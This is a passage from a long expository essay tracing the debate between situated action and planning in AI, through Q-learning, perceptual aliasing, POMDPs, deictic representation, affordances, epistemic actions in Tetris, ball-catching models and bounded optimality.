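His robots showed that a machine can get around a cluttered room without a central map. The slogan is less convincing when the robot needs to know about something it cannot see. Jill Larkin, a psychologist whose work Vera and Simon discuss, observed 100 errors that people made while brewing coffee. Seventy occurred because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full. A robot cannot find out what is in an opaque pot by looking again, and it cannot sense future events, such as a cook arriving in an hour.

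Another problem with the design was that a purely reactive robot typically needed more sensors or processors to take on a new task, as Reid Simmons, a roboticist on the same panel as Agre, pointed out. The later history of robot vacuum cleaners fits both sides of the argument. The Roomba, which Brooks's company iRobot introduced in 2002, cleaned floors without a map, but in 2015 the company released a model that built one.

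### Vera and Simon's reply

Herbert Simon and the psychologist Alonso Vera took the critics to be denying that manipulating symbols could explain everyday action. Simon had spent decades explaining thought in that way. He was still an unlikely opponent, because some of his own work was close to the critics' views. The creature he described in 1956 managed in a maze without a map, and Agre and Chapman cited his later remark that an ant's path may be complicated only because the beach is.

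They defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that stands for something. By this definition, Pengi uses symbols. "The-bee-I-am-attacking" is a symbol even though it refers to different bees at different times, just as the pronoun "it" can refer to different things. They called Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" because the robots turn sonar readings into numbers, process them and issue commands to the motors.

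Vera and Simon then described programs that used plans and internal models to handle fast-moving tasks. Phoenix fought simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Each of its bulldozers had reflexes that moved it away from approaching flames within seconds, while a slower system planned where the bulldozers should go over the next few hours. Navlab, a robot vehicle, drove itself along a half-mile suburban course with three intersections at 8 to 10 miles an hour, and had exceeded 40 on a public highway. In one version, a neural network that had learned from a human driver kept it on the road, and a symbolic system with a map took over when it had to decide where to turn. Phoenix was only a simulation, but Navlab drove on real streets, so the claim that planning is too slow for the real world was false as a general rule.

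They also gave a situated solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that seems well suited to planning. The player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In the situated solution, the player finds the largest disc that is not yet on the target peg and tries to move it there. If other discs block the move, the player tries to move the largest of them to the remaining peg, and so on. The player doesn't need to remember earlier steps, and the method still works if somebody rearranges the discs halfway through. Beginners often use some version of this method, but as they improve they tend to shift towards planning the movement of whole stacks.

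Suchman wrote in her 1987 book that a canoeist might plan a course down a set of rapids, but that "you effectively abandon the plan" when handling the canoe. Vera and Simon replied that a canoeist who expects to do that should stay out of the water. They argued that a good plan keeps the canoe in the main current, reduces the number of emergencies and includes ways of getting back on course. They used the term "strategy" for a plan in which each action depends on current information, and suggested that most human plans are of this kind.

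Suchman answered that she had not denied that people make plans or that plans matter. She wanted to know how people use plans while acting, which the planning theory took for granted. Agre's reply, *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993), objected to the way Vera and Simon absorbed his work into their own vocabulary. He had already addressed similar suggestions in his thesis, where he conceded that one could call Pengi's network a plan, but only by using the word "so broadly as to border on uselessness".

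William Clancey, who had spent years building expert systems, gave the fullest of the three answers. In *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) accused Vera and Simon of a category error. People make and interpret symbols such as words and drawings. Scientists can also use symbols to describe what happens in a brain, but this does not mean that the brain contains them or works by interpreting them. Biologists read DNA as a code, for example, but the organism that carries it does not interpret it. Clancey also thought Vera and Simon's definition was too broad to be useful because it put vending machines, cats and people in the same class. He accepted symbolic models as descriptions of behaviour and did not object to planning. In his view, perceiving and moving shape each other continuously in the brain, and a model that retrieves stored descriptions and acts on them leaves this out. He drew on a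 theory by the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman for the mechanism, but its details were much more speculative than his criticism of the word "symbol".

By this point the two sides agreed on more than they admitted. The critics accepted that people use plans, and Vera and Simon accepted that any internal model is incomplete and needs constant correction. Engineers were already building compromises between the two positions. James Firby, another member of Agre's panel, had a system in which a plan was a list of tasks, each with a test for success and several possible methods, and the robot chose a method only when it was about to act. The demonstrations had shown that much purposeful action does not need a complete prior plan, and that a machine with plans and models can still react quickly.

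Vera and Simon showed that programs can imitate skilled behaviour, but this did little to settle whether human skill depends on manipulating symbols. Unlike the question of whether Pengi uses symbols, that is not mostly a matter of definition. They were least persuasive about the network that steered Navlab. In a footnote they wrote that they believed it was symbolic, but they declined to argue for this.

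### From plans to policies

Vera and Simon's "strategy" is very nearly what reinforcement learning calls a policy, so the argument against rigid plans is an argument for policies. Suppose the robot in the kitchen with a cook has to follow a timetable with its camera switched off. Its best timetable is to wipe at every step, which is worth 6.5 from a clean start. Alternating between leaving the kitchen alone and wiping it is worth about 6.33. The policy of wiping unless someone is cooking is worth 7.44, so the robot gains 0.94 by looking. An MDP already accounts for this advantage of situated action.

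Pengi follows a policy, if we count the positions of its markers as part of the state. Like any policy, it is optimal for some reward, but Agre and Chapman found it by studying the game, and neither its design nor its operation involved maximisation. Pengi therefore shows that competent action does not have to come from explicit maximising, though a reward-maximisation model can still describe it. Brooks's attack on world models has similarly limited force against reward-maximisation models, because an agent can follow a policy without consulting a world model. Later theorems concern whether an agent that succeeds at many different tasks must contain a world model anyway.

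The objection about the amount of computation also applies to MDPs, although the computation happens at a different time. A planner searches when it needs to act. Someone who solves an MDP completely can do the work in advance, but has to cover every state the agent might meet. On a board with 100 squares, there are about 94 million ways to place four named bees on different squares, or about 3.9 million if it doesn't matter which bee is which. Deictic representation reduces the number of states further by ignoring most of the bees most of the time, and researchers soon tried to do the same in programs that learn from rewards.

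Agre and Chapman's complaint about matching names to things also applies to the states in reward-maximisation models. They had to decide that "the-bee-I-am-attacking" was worth registering before Pengi could respond to it. Clancey made the point more generally when he wrote that existing programs could construct new problems and alternatives, but only from categories that somebody had supplied.

The photocopier shows how hard it can be to supply the right observations. In another of Suchman's recordings, a user with a document of several pages puts only the first page in the feeder, and the machine makes four copies of it. The user asks, "So it made four of the first?" Any onlooker familiar with the copier would realise from this question that something is wrong, but the sensors can't distinguish the first page of a long document from a one-page document. A defender of the framework can add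 the user's words to the observations, but, as with the worn cloth in the kitchen, someone or some learning process first has to identify them as relevant.

Suchman also raised a difficulty about goals. She observed that when people fail to make themselves understood, they do not always look for a better way to express the same intention. What they intend can depend on how the other person responds, and the response can make their intention clearer to them. A standard reward model fixes the reward before the interaction starts. It can represent someone finding out what they want by treating the true reward as a hidden part of the state that the person gradually learns about. But this assumes that the true reward was definite from the start, which is doubtful if the conversation helped to form the intention.

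## Reinforcement learning takes up situated action, 1989 to 2002

Agre and Chapman had to work out good play and wire it into Pengi. Chapman did the same for his next program, Sonja, which played a different video game. By 1990 he was working with the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling at Teleos Research, a company in Palo Alto, on programs that would learn their own policies from reward. *Acting to Gain Information* (Rosenschein, Burns and colleagues, 1993), a report to NASA that covers this work, gives the reasons: writing a policy by hand is slow and error-prone, and the result may fail badly when the environment changes.

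Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard, at the University of Rochester, had come to a similar view. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991), they called systems that learn from reward "both situated and adaptive". Such a system goes straight from its situation to an action without searching for a plan, as Pengi does, but unlike Pengi it learns its policy by trial and error.

### Learning without a model

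To solve the Bellman equations for the kitchen, we needed to know how often a clean kitchen becomes dirty. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, does without this information. The robot keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number is its estimate of the discounted rewards it will earn if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each time the robot takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it changes one entry:

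Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here γ is the discount, "max" picks the best-rated action b in the new state, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the difference between the robot's old estimate and a new one that uses what just happened.

Suppose the discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the robot rates wiping a dirty kitchen at 2 and its best action in a clean kitchen at 6. It wipes a dirty kitchen, receives a reward of −0.2 and finds the kitchen clean. This outcome gives a new estimate of −0.2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.2, which is 3.2 more than the old rating. The robot adds half the difference to its old rating, which rises from 2 to 3.6. With enough experience, the rating would approach 7, the correct value in the two-state kitchen.

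Watkins showed that Q-learning finds an optimal policy for an MDP if the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks in the right way. The robot therefore has to take some actions that look worse, and Kaelbling studied how it should choose them. *Interval-based Techniques* explains her interval estimation algorithm, which picks the action whose success rate has the highest upper confidence limit. If one way of wiping has worked 60 times out of 100 and another has worked twice in five tries, the upper 95% limits are about 69% and 77%. The robot tries the second method again because that method might still be better.

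Kaelbling developed this algorithm in her book *Learning in Embedded Systems* (1993). She called a system "embedded" if it interacts continually with a changing world. But her agent interacts with that world only through its inputs and outputs, so in Demski and Garrabrant's later terms it is more like Alexei than Emmy.

### Deciding which differences matter

Q-learning needs no model of how the world behaves, but someone has to supply the states, and its table of values soon becomes too large to fill. The visual system that Chapman and Kaelbling hoped to train produced more than a hundred bits, or yes-or-no signals, which allows over 10³⁰ different inputs, most of which a learner would never encounter.

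Chapman and Kaelbling (1991), in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the G algorithm. It begins by ignoring every bit, which reduces the table to a single row. It then collects statistics on what happens when each bit is on and when it is off. If a bit makes a significant difference to the rewards or to the value of an action, the algorithm splits the row in two and repeats the process within each half, building a tree of distinctions.

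Savage left the choice of distinctions to judgment and experience. The G algorithm makes part of that choice with a statistical test, but it can choose only among the bits it receives. Chapman and Kaelbling worked with Amazon, the game Sonja had played, in which the player throws blades at ghosts. The reward was 10 for killing a ghost and −0.1 for a throw that did not coincide with a kill. They knew from Sonja that a good player needs only the ghost's direction and whether it is lined up with the player. But dozens of time steps could pass between a throw and a kill, so the learner could hardly connect the two. They therefore added a bit that was on whenever a blade in flight would hit the ghost if the ghost stayed in its path. Rosenschein and colleagues conceded that a realistic visual system would not produce such inputs.

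Chapman and Kaelbling reported that G reliably found the optimal policy in a domain where none of their runs with a neural network did. But G tests one bit at a time, so it can miss bits that matter only in combination. Suppose a robot should clean a room only when exactly one of the room's two lamps is on, and each lamp is on half the time, independently of the other. The state of one lamp alone doesn't change the expected value of cleaning, so G would have no basis for making the first split.

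### Perceptual aliasing

Whitehead and Ballard reduced the number of inputs the way Pengi did. Their simulated robot had to pick up the green block from a pile of coloured blocks, and it could attend to only two objects at a time, each selected by a marker. The first marker set where the robot's hand would act, and the second only gathered information. The robot received 20 bits of input, mostly about the two marked objects, and had 14 actions, six of which only moved the second marker.

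With so little information, different scenes can look identical. If the second marker is on a blue block, for instance, the robot may be unable to tell whether the green block has other blocks on top of it. Whitehead and Ballard called this perceptual aliasing. Because of this, the robot had to look at the right blocks to learn the task, but it couldn't tell which blocks those were without already knowing something about the task.

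Whitehead and Ballard showed that aliasing can disrupt Q-learning even when the same action is best in two scenes that look the same. In their example, an agent moves along a row of eight squares numbered 0 to 7 and receives a reward of 5,000 for reaching the last one. The discount factor is 0.8, and moving right is always best. Squares 2 and 5 look the same, so they share an entry in the Q-table, although their true values are 2,048 and 4,000 respectively.

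If the agent always moves right and passes through both squares equally often, the shared value settles at about 2,690. The value of square 4, one step before square 5, settles at 0.8 times that, or about 2,150. At square 3, going back to square 2 now looks better than going on to square 4, so the agent turns round. Once it stops reaching square 5, the shared value falls and moving right looks best again, so the agent never stops switching between policies.

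To avoid this, Whitehead and Ballard had the robot look around before each action that affected the blocks. Four shifts of attention gave it up to five views of the same scene, and it normally acted on the view with the highest estimated value. If the outcome was worse than estimated, the robot reset that value to zero. The value of an ambiguous view averages better scenes with worse ones, so it eventually proves too high in one of the worse scenes, and the view loses its influence on the robot's actions.

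The method worked on piles of four blocks. At first the robot used nearly all of the 30 moves it was allowed, but after a few hundred piles it averaged just under 12, about 25% more than the minimum. It mastered uncovered green blocks before buried ones. The method assumes a world without chance. If a stack toppled unexpectedly, the robot could discard a good view. The method also assumes that every scene has at least one unambiguous view, which rules out tasks that require memory. Whitehead and Ballard's example was a bus driver who hears the bell and has to remember it until the next stop.

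### A corridor with a charger

A simpler case shows why memory matters. A robot is in a corridor of four squares, numbered from left to right, with a charger on square 3. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits an end wall. It can sense only whether it is on the charger, so squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same. It is equally likely to start on any of those three.

A fixed rule from observations to actions has to prescribe the same move on all three squares, and either choice leaves the robot stuck from some starting point:

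| Rule | Moves from 1 | Moves from 2 | Moves from 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2 | 1 | never arrives | none |
| Always left | never arrives | never arrives | 1 | none |
| Toss a coin each time | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Right twice, then left | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the robot chooses its direction by tossing a coin, it eventually reaches the goal, and a coin that favours right about 72% of the time reduces the average to about 2.9 moves. The last rule does better because the robot counts its moves, which amounts to adding part of its history to the state.

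The belief state of a POMDP is a systematic way of using the history. Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra worked through a corridor much like this one in a 1998 paper that helped to bring POMDPs into artificial intelligence from operations research. After each action a and observation o, the agent recalculates the probability b of every state:

new b(s′) is proportional to P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

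The sum over all the states s that the agent might have been in gives the probability of ending up in s′. The first factor adjusts this probability for what the agent observed.

Suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, leaving it where it was. It starts with a probability of 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4, and tries to move right. Before it checks its sensor, the probabilities for squares 1 to 4 are 0.033, 0.333, 0.3 and 0.333. The sensor then detects no charger, which rules out square 3. Dividing the other three probabilities by their total of 0.7 gives 0.048 for square 1 and 0.476 each for squares 2 and 4. If the robot tries to move right again and still finds no charger, the probability of square 4 rises to 0.83, so it should turn round.

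The belief state solves the aliasing problem in principle, but the robot needs a model specifying that the corridor has four squares, how often its wheels slip and what its sensor registers on each square. If there were a fifth square that the model left out, the robot's calculations would omit it, just as the householder had never considered the dog. The belief state therefore brings back the model of the world that Q-learning had made unnecessary, along with the list of possible situations that Suchman and Agre had refused to take for granted. A program can instead try to construct its state from experience, an approach that later became a principle of its own.

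### The deictic learner that did worse

A few markers and a short memory might still have made such a list unnecessary. Hardly anyone had compared this approach with the obvious alternative until Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, including Kaelbling, did so at MIT in *Learning with Deictic Representation* (2002). They expected the deictic learners to do better, but they titled the conference version of their report *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*.

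The task was again to pick up a green block, this time with a red block on top. In a second version, a blue block stood nearby as a distraction. One learner perceived everything, with an arbitrary name for each block. Two deictic learners each had a movable focus and one extra marker. The "focused" learner received information about the block in focus, and the "wide" learner about both marked blocks. All three learners received a reward of 5 for picking up the green block and lost 0.2 for an impossible action or 0.1 for any other step.

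When Finney and colleagues trained all three learners with neural networks, the one with named blocks did best in both versions, although the deictic learners should have had a large advantage because they had far fewer possible inputs. The learner with named blocks had about 10 billion in the first version and 3 trillion in the second, which added the blue block, though many of these could never occur. The focused learner had 512 and the wide learner 4,096 in both versions. Adding the blue block made the deictic learners worse, even though they should have benefited from being able to ignore it.

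The researchers then tried a modified G algorithm that could make distinctions about the recent past. The deictic learners improved faster at first but never fully learned the task, and the learner with named blocks made no progress.

Much of the difficulty came from exploration. A learner has to try random actions, and for a deictic learner these often move the focus. "Pick up" then applies to a different block, and the learner cannot directly see where its focus is. Finney and colleagues checked two other explanations, the number of available actions and the length of the best sequence, and neither accounted for the difference. When they changed "pick up" so that it always took the top block of the stack in focus, the deictic learners did about as well as the others in the first version and slightly better in the second. But this change removed much of the dependence on attention that had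 made the deictic approach interesting.

Memory caused further problems. The G algorithm built separate branches for "I was looking at green, then looked up" and "I was looking at green, then looked down, up and up again", although both describe the same situation. Its trees kept growing until they reached a limit of 10,000 nodes. Some histories also lacked the information the robot needed. If the robot looks at the table and then jumps to a red block, nothing in its recent past shows whether the green block is underneath. It could find out by looking down, but it has to learn that this is worth doing. Finney and colleagues wrote that past observations are not useful "until a good policy is available", which is the same problem Whitehead and Ballard had faced.

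The experiment covers one small task and the learning methods of its time, so it does not show that deictic representation is a bad idea. The best deictic policy is simple: find the green block, look up to the top of its stack, move that block aside and repeat. It works for any number of blocks, whereas the policy for named blocks has to repeat the same rule for every possible assignment of names. A representation can make a good policy easy to state but hard to learn. Pengi avoided this problem because its designers had already decided where it should look. Robotics researchers have continued to use deictic representation. *Deictic Image Maps* (2018) applied it to learning how to handle objects regardless of their position and angle.

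### Learning what can be done

Later researchers took up another idea about situated action, the psychologist James Gibson's concept of affordances. An affordance is a possibility for action that depends on both the creature and its surroundings, as water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) defines affordances within an ordinary MDP. Each action has an intent, the result it is supposed to have, expressed as probabilities over the next state. A state affords the action if the actual probabilities are close enough to the intended ones. This doesn't depend on whether the action is a good idea, so a coffee machine affords making coffee even late at night, when drinking it would be unwise.

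An agent that considers only the actions its situation affords has less to calculate and less to learn. In grid worlds more than about 15 squares wide, affordances made planning much faster. Khetarpal and colleagues also trained models to predict movement in a box divided by a wall, then tested them on a step longer than any in the training data. When the way was clear, all five models that had learned affordances predicted the movement well, as did one of five ordinary models. When the wall was in the way, an ordinary model could predict that the agent would pass through it, while the affordance model ruled the step out.

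Their guarantee for planning with intents in place of the true probabilities is weaker than these results might suggest. It limits the loss of value to 2εγR/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor, R is the largest possible reward and ε measures the mismatch between intended and actual outcomes. If γ is 0.9, R is 1 and ε is 0.05, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 9, when the highest value any policy could achieve is 10.

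*Rediscovering Affordance* (2021) has since used reinforcement learning to model how people perceive affordances, with two user studies and a virtual robot. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, place affordance learning in the same tradition as Pengi, Whitehead and Ballard's robot and POMDPs. But affordance learning does not remove the obstacle that stopped the deictic learners, because Khetarpal and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state and that somebody has specified the intents. A kitchen robot could learn this way that it cannot wipe a counter covered with dishes, but its state would already have to include the dishes, and its designer would have to specify that wiping is meant to leave the counter clean.

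## Skilled human action and optimal models, from 1994

Suchman and Agre made claims about people as well as machines, but programs such as Pengi could only show how a machine might act. From the 1990s, cognitive scientists measured skilled people closely enough to compare them with models. Some of their findings looked like evidence against optimisation. Players of a fast video game made moves that seemed to waste time, and people catching balls seemed to ignore where the ball would land. Modellers then tried to show that an optimal agent with human limitations would behave the same way.

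### Wasted moves in Tetris

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time down a board ten squares wide. The player can shift a piece sideways or rotate it, and scores by filling rows. The pieces fall faster as the game goes on, so a good player would seem to have no time for unnecessary moves.

In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994), Kirsh and Maglio recorded the timing of every keystroke as people played Tetris. They also built a program, RoboTetris, based on the standard theory of the time. It registers the piece and the outline of the pile below, picks the best place, works out the shortest series of moves and only then starts moving the piece. In their version of the game, pieces turned only anticlockwise, a quarter-turn at a time. A piece with four distinct orientations needs zero, one, two or three turns, and if these are equally likely, someone who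 plans first should average 1.5 turns.

People turned the pieces more often than that. They also started early, often within 400 to 600 milliseconds of a piece appearing and occasionally within 100, when part of it was still hidden. Kirsh and Maglio doubted that players were acting on a first guess and then correcting it. They argued that players whose guesses were so often wrong would do better to wait, because a player who turns a piece too far has to turn it up to three more times, which can take 750 milliseconds.

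Kirsh and Maglio's own explanation was that the extra turns helped players think. A player can turn a piece on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds. They estimated from a pilot test with three players that imagining a quarter-turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. They called such moves epistemic actions, meaning physical actions whose main function is to save memory, save mental steps or prevent mistakes in thinking. They distinguished these from pragmatic actions, which bring the goal physically nearer.

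The estimate for imagined turns is probably too high. The test measured how long players took to judge whether two shapes were the same, which includes the time to look at them and press a button. The response times on Kirsh and Maglio's graph were all between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds for shapes up to a half-turn apart, so each quarter-turn probably added no more than about 350 milliseconds. They allowed 200 milliseconds for choosing the key, which brings a real turn to about 300 milliseconds, so the advantage of turning the real piece may be small.

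Other extra moves gave players information that they could not have got by thinking. Pieces enter the screen gradually, and turning one reveals its full shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players turned pieces early more often when neither the visible part nor its column was enough to identify the piece, although none of those interviewed had noticed that the columns differed. Before about 1% of drops, players also slid the piece to the side wall and back, apparently to count the squares to the correct column. They usually dropped pieces from a height of 13 to 16 squares, depending on their skill, but from 19 or 20 after checking against the wall.

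In a POMDP, checks like this already have a value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misplacing a piece loses the player 10 points and moving it to the wall first loses 0.5 points' worth of time. When the piece is high up and the player misjudges the column one time in ten, the check saves an average of 1 point and is worth making. Lower down, where the player misjudges it one time in a hundred, the check saves only 0.1 points, less than the 0.5 it loses.

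Reward-maximisation models have more trouble accounting for a Tetris player who turns a fully visible piece to avoid imagining the turn. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the turn, so in a standard POMDP it only loses time. Kirsh and Maglio compared the player with someone shopping for a camera. An economist can calculate the value of visiting one more shop from the spread of prices, without knowing how the shopper thinks, but the value of an extra turn in Tetris depends on what the player is working out at that moment.

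Kirsh and Maglio suggested that planning programs could use states with two parts, one physical and one informational. Moving a Tetris piece left and then back again would leave the physical part unchanged but might improve the informational part. A reward-maximisation model can include epistemic actions in this way, but the modeller needs a theory of the player's mind to specify the informational part.

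Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, questioned whether epistemic and pragmatic actions are distinct, because they overlap so much. Kirsh and Maglio had accepted that rotating a piece once can both orient it and help the player identify it. This overlap makes it hard to classify moves as one or the other, but it is less of a problem for a reward-maximisation model, which can add up all the effects of a move.

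### Whether experts do it more

If extra turns are part of the skill, better players should make more of them. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (1996), followed two beginners through about 20 hours of practice each. They reported one player's results in detail, using only the slow parts of his games. He made extra turns with 4% of pieces as a beginner, 5% at an intermediate level and 7% at the level they called expert. The rate differed between shapes, which suggests the extra turns were not just slips of the finger.

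Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, collected 173 games from 59 players, most of them at two Tetris tournaments. By their looser measures, extra moves became more common as weak players improved, then almost disappeared among the best. In a game of 1,281 pieces, one player scored over a million points while turning a piece further than necessary once and turning a piece both ways five times. Destefano and colleagues estimated that after 20 hours Maglio and Kirsh's learners would have reached only the second-lowest of their five skill groups.

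The experiments are not directly comparable. In the tournament version, the whole piece was visible from the start, so players had nothing to uncover. They could also turn it in either direction. Researchers also cannot tell from keystrokes whether a player is using the screen to think or has changed their mind. But the tournament results make it unlikely that the best players depend on extra turns.

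Destefano and colleagues explained the decline by proposing that people get information from their heads or from the world, whichever takes less time or effort. As players get faster at imagining a turn, physically making one is no longer worthwhile. Their account uses optimisation to explain behaviour that had seemed to be evidence against it.

### Vegetables in rows

Kirsh (1995), in *The Intelligent Use of Space*, looked for similar tricks in slower activities such as cooking, packing and assembly. One cook wanted to spread sliced tomatoes, mushrooms and peppers evenly around an unfamiliar oval platter. She laid each vegetable out in a row and watched how much of each row was left, rather than counting the slices or measuring the platter. This worked because people judge lengths more reliably than areas or volumes. Another cook cut a stick of butter nearly in half and laid the knife on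 the piece she had measured, perhaps to mark it, though Kirsh noted that this also kept the counter clean.

Kirsh tested whether an arrangement is purely informational by asking whether an oracle that answered questions instantly would do just as well. An oracle could tell the first cook how many slices remained, but it could not slice a tomato.

Arranging objects can in principle save a lot of work. Suppose a mechanic is reassembling an alternator from 20 parts, and only one of the remaining parts fits at each step. Without knowing the order, the mechanic may need to try 20 parts, then 19, and so on, up to 210 tries. If the mechanic laid the parts out in order while removing them, 20 tries are enough. But Kirsh thought such calculations were a poor guide to real people, who have shortcuts of their own, and he did not try to estimate how much work his cooks saved. His examples make it plausible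 that the arrangements help, but they cannot show that anyone arranged things optimally.

Arranging the world can also simplify the representation an agent needs. One of Chapman's programs copied a tower of lettered blocks using visual markers like Pengi's. To copy several towers, it would have needed extra markers, and so a larger state, to keep track of which were originals and which were copies. Kirsh pointed out that it could manage with the markers it had if the originals, the copies and the spare blocks each had their own area of the floor.

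### Catching a ball

A baseball outfielder may have about three seconds to reach a high ball. Wind, spin and air resistance make it difficult to predict where the ball will land. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman suggested that the fielder could use the angle of his gaze instead.

To see why this works, ignore air resistance and suppose that the fielder is already standing where the ball will land. If the ball has a horizontal speed v and lands after T seconds, then after t seconds it is a horizontal distance v(T − t) from him and at a height of ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of α, the angle at which he looks up:

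tan α = gt/(2v)

The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate. For a ball that travels 30 metres in three seconds, the tangent rises by about 0.49 every second. If the tangent rises faster and faster, the ball is going over the fielder's head and he should run back. If the rise slows, he should run in. By running so that the rate stays constant, he can reach the ball without working out where it will land.

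Researchers have proposed three other rules, mainly for balls hit to one side. The fielder might keep the ball in a constant compass direction, turn his gaze to keep up with that direction, or run so that the ball seems to rise along a straight line. Gigerenzer has used the gaze rule as an example of how people can do without complicated predictions.

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, treated the fielder's problem as a POMDP. The state consists of the position and velocity of the ball and the fielder, together with the direction of the fielder's gaze. At each step, the fielder chooses how hard to run, in which direction, and how fast to turn his gaze. He runs more slowly backwards than forwards, and he sees the ball less accurately when it is far away or off to the side. He keeps a best estimate of every position and a measure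 of how uncertain it is. He then looks for the actions that minimise

cost = w₀ × (final distance from the ball)² + w₁ × final uncertainty + w₂ × uncertainty along the way + effort

where w₀, w₁ and w₂ are weights. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising a reward with the opposite sign. The simulated fielder carries out the first step of his plan, takes another look and plans again.

The simulated fielder's behaviour fit all four rules, although none of them is in the model. He started close enough to the landing point to watch the ball throughout. He ran along a curved path, as people do, and tan α rose steadily. The rules held about as precisely as in experiments with people, even when Belousov and colleagues doubled all the distances.

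They then sent the ball too far over the fielder's head for him to reach it by running backwards. He turned away from the ball, sprinted, and looked round again when he was close enough. All four rules failed, even once he was watching the ball again. Good outfielders sometimes turn their backs on the ball, so the rules cannot be a complete account of catching.

Prediction was more useful when it was reliable and the fielder's reactions were slow. In that case, he ran to the predicted landing point as fast as he could. When his predictions were unreliable, he looked back at the ball several times on the way. With slow reactions and unreliable predictions, he missed the ball.

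After this, evidence that fielders follow a gaze rule no longer counts against optimisation, because an optimiser may run along the same path as a fielder who knows only the rule. For the same reason, the evidence does not count in favour of optimisation. If a fielder does know only the rule, the model explains why the rule is a good one, just as the engineer's equations explained the wiping machine.

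The paper's title also overstates the result. To make the problem manageable, Belousov and colleagues assumed that future observations would be the most likely ones, and they acknowledged that the resulting policy is not quite optimal. To compensate for this assumption, they added a penalty by hand for uncertainty along the way. The penalty gives the fielder a reason to watch the ball, which he must do to follow a gaze rule. Adding it was principled, because a more exact calculation produces such a term by itself, but they did not report what happens without it.

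### Optimal programs for limited machines

The simulated fielder has limited eyesight and speed, but his reaction time is fixed, so a harder calculation does not take him longer. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), addressed this gap by including the time an agent spends computing. For example, a chess program that always finds the best move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

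Their alternative was to choose the best program instead of the best action. For a machine M and a set of environments **E**, a bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**)

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l. The program's slowness affects its score, because the world carries on while it computes.

In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three rules for making a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine has exactly ten seconds, it should use the slowest rule. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment during those ten seconds, the slowest rule has only a 30% chance of finishing and is worth 0.21 on average. The 5-second rule has a 50% chance and is worth 0.25, and no sequence of the three rules does better. Russell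 and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts letters. When six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of rules beat the best single rule by about 7% on the same hardware.

Any finite set of programs has a best one, but finding it can be hopeless. The number of possible programs for a computer with eight megabytes of memory is 2 to the power of about 67 million, and Russell and Subramanian did not say which one plays the best chess. Which program is best also depends on **E**, which the designer still has to specify.

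Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, the theorist specifies a task, the mental operations available and the resources each uses, then works out which strategy best balances performance against resource use and compares it with what people do. In 2022, Antti Oulasvirta, Jussi Jokinen and Andrew Howes used a closely related approach, computational rationality, as the basis for a theory of how people interact with computers. They treat a user with limited vision, memory and control of movement as facing a POMDP, and use reinforcement learning to find a good policy. In an earlier model of touchscreen typing by Jokinen and others, a simulated typist learned by trial and error when to watch the keys and when to check the text, and its eye and finger movements resembled people's.

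### Costs chosen after the fact

Any policy is optimal under some reward, and adding a penalty for mental effort gives the modeller even more ways to fit the data. In Tetris, such a model can explain opposite results. If imagining a turn gets quicker with practice, the model predicts fewer extra turns, as Destefano and colleagues found. If practice speeds up the fingers more than the imagination, it predicts more extra turns, as Maglio and Kirsh found. Testing the model would require measuring how quickly the same players imagine turns and make them as they improve.

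Defenders reply that modellers can set the limits in advance from other evidence. Belousov and colleagues did this for running speed, using Usain Bolt's sprint data and the world records for running backwards. They did not adjust these numbers to fit anyone's catches. But few outfielders are as fast as Bolt, and a slower fielder would have to turn his back on balls that Bolt could reach while watching them.

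Experimenters can also change the penalties for time and mistakes and see whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts. When people estimate a number, they often start from a first guess and adjust it too little. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues reported in 2018 that people adjusted less when taking longer was penalised more heavily, and more when mistakes were penalised more heavily. This is better evidence than a fit to existing data, because the prediction could have failed. But many theories of mental effort would predict changes in the same direction, so the result does not show that people adjust by the optimal amount.

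### The threat of a regress

Deciding how long to think also takes time, so an agent that tries to optimise its own thinking seems to need a further calculation to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) raise this objection to models that penalise computation. They add that such models replace one difficult optimisation problem with another, and that the agent would have to perceive all the relevant penalties.

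Russell and Subramanian had a good answer to the regress. A bounded-optimal program doesn't need to calculate the value of its own thinking. It only needs to do better than the other programs the machine could run, and a designer can choose it beforehand. In people, evolution or practice might do the choosing. A Tetris player who wastes time gets lower scores and may drop the habit without estimating how much it lowered them.

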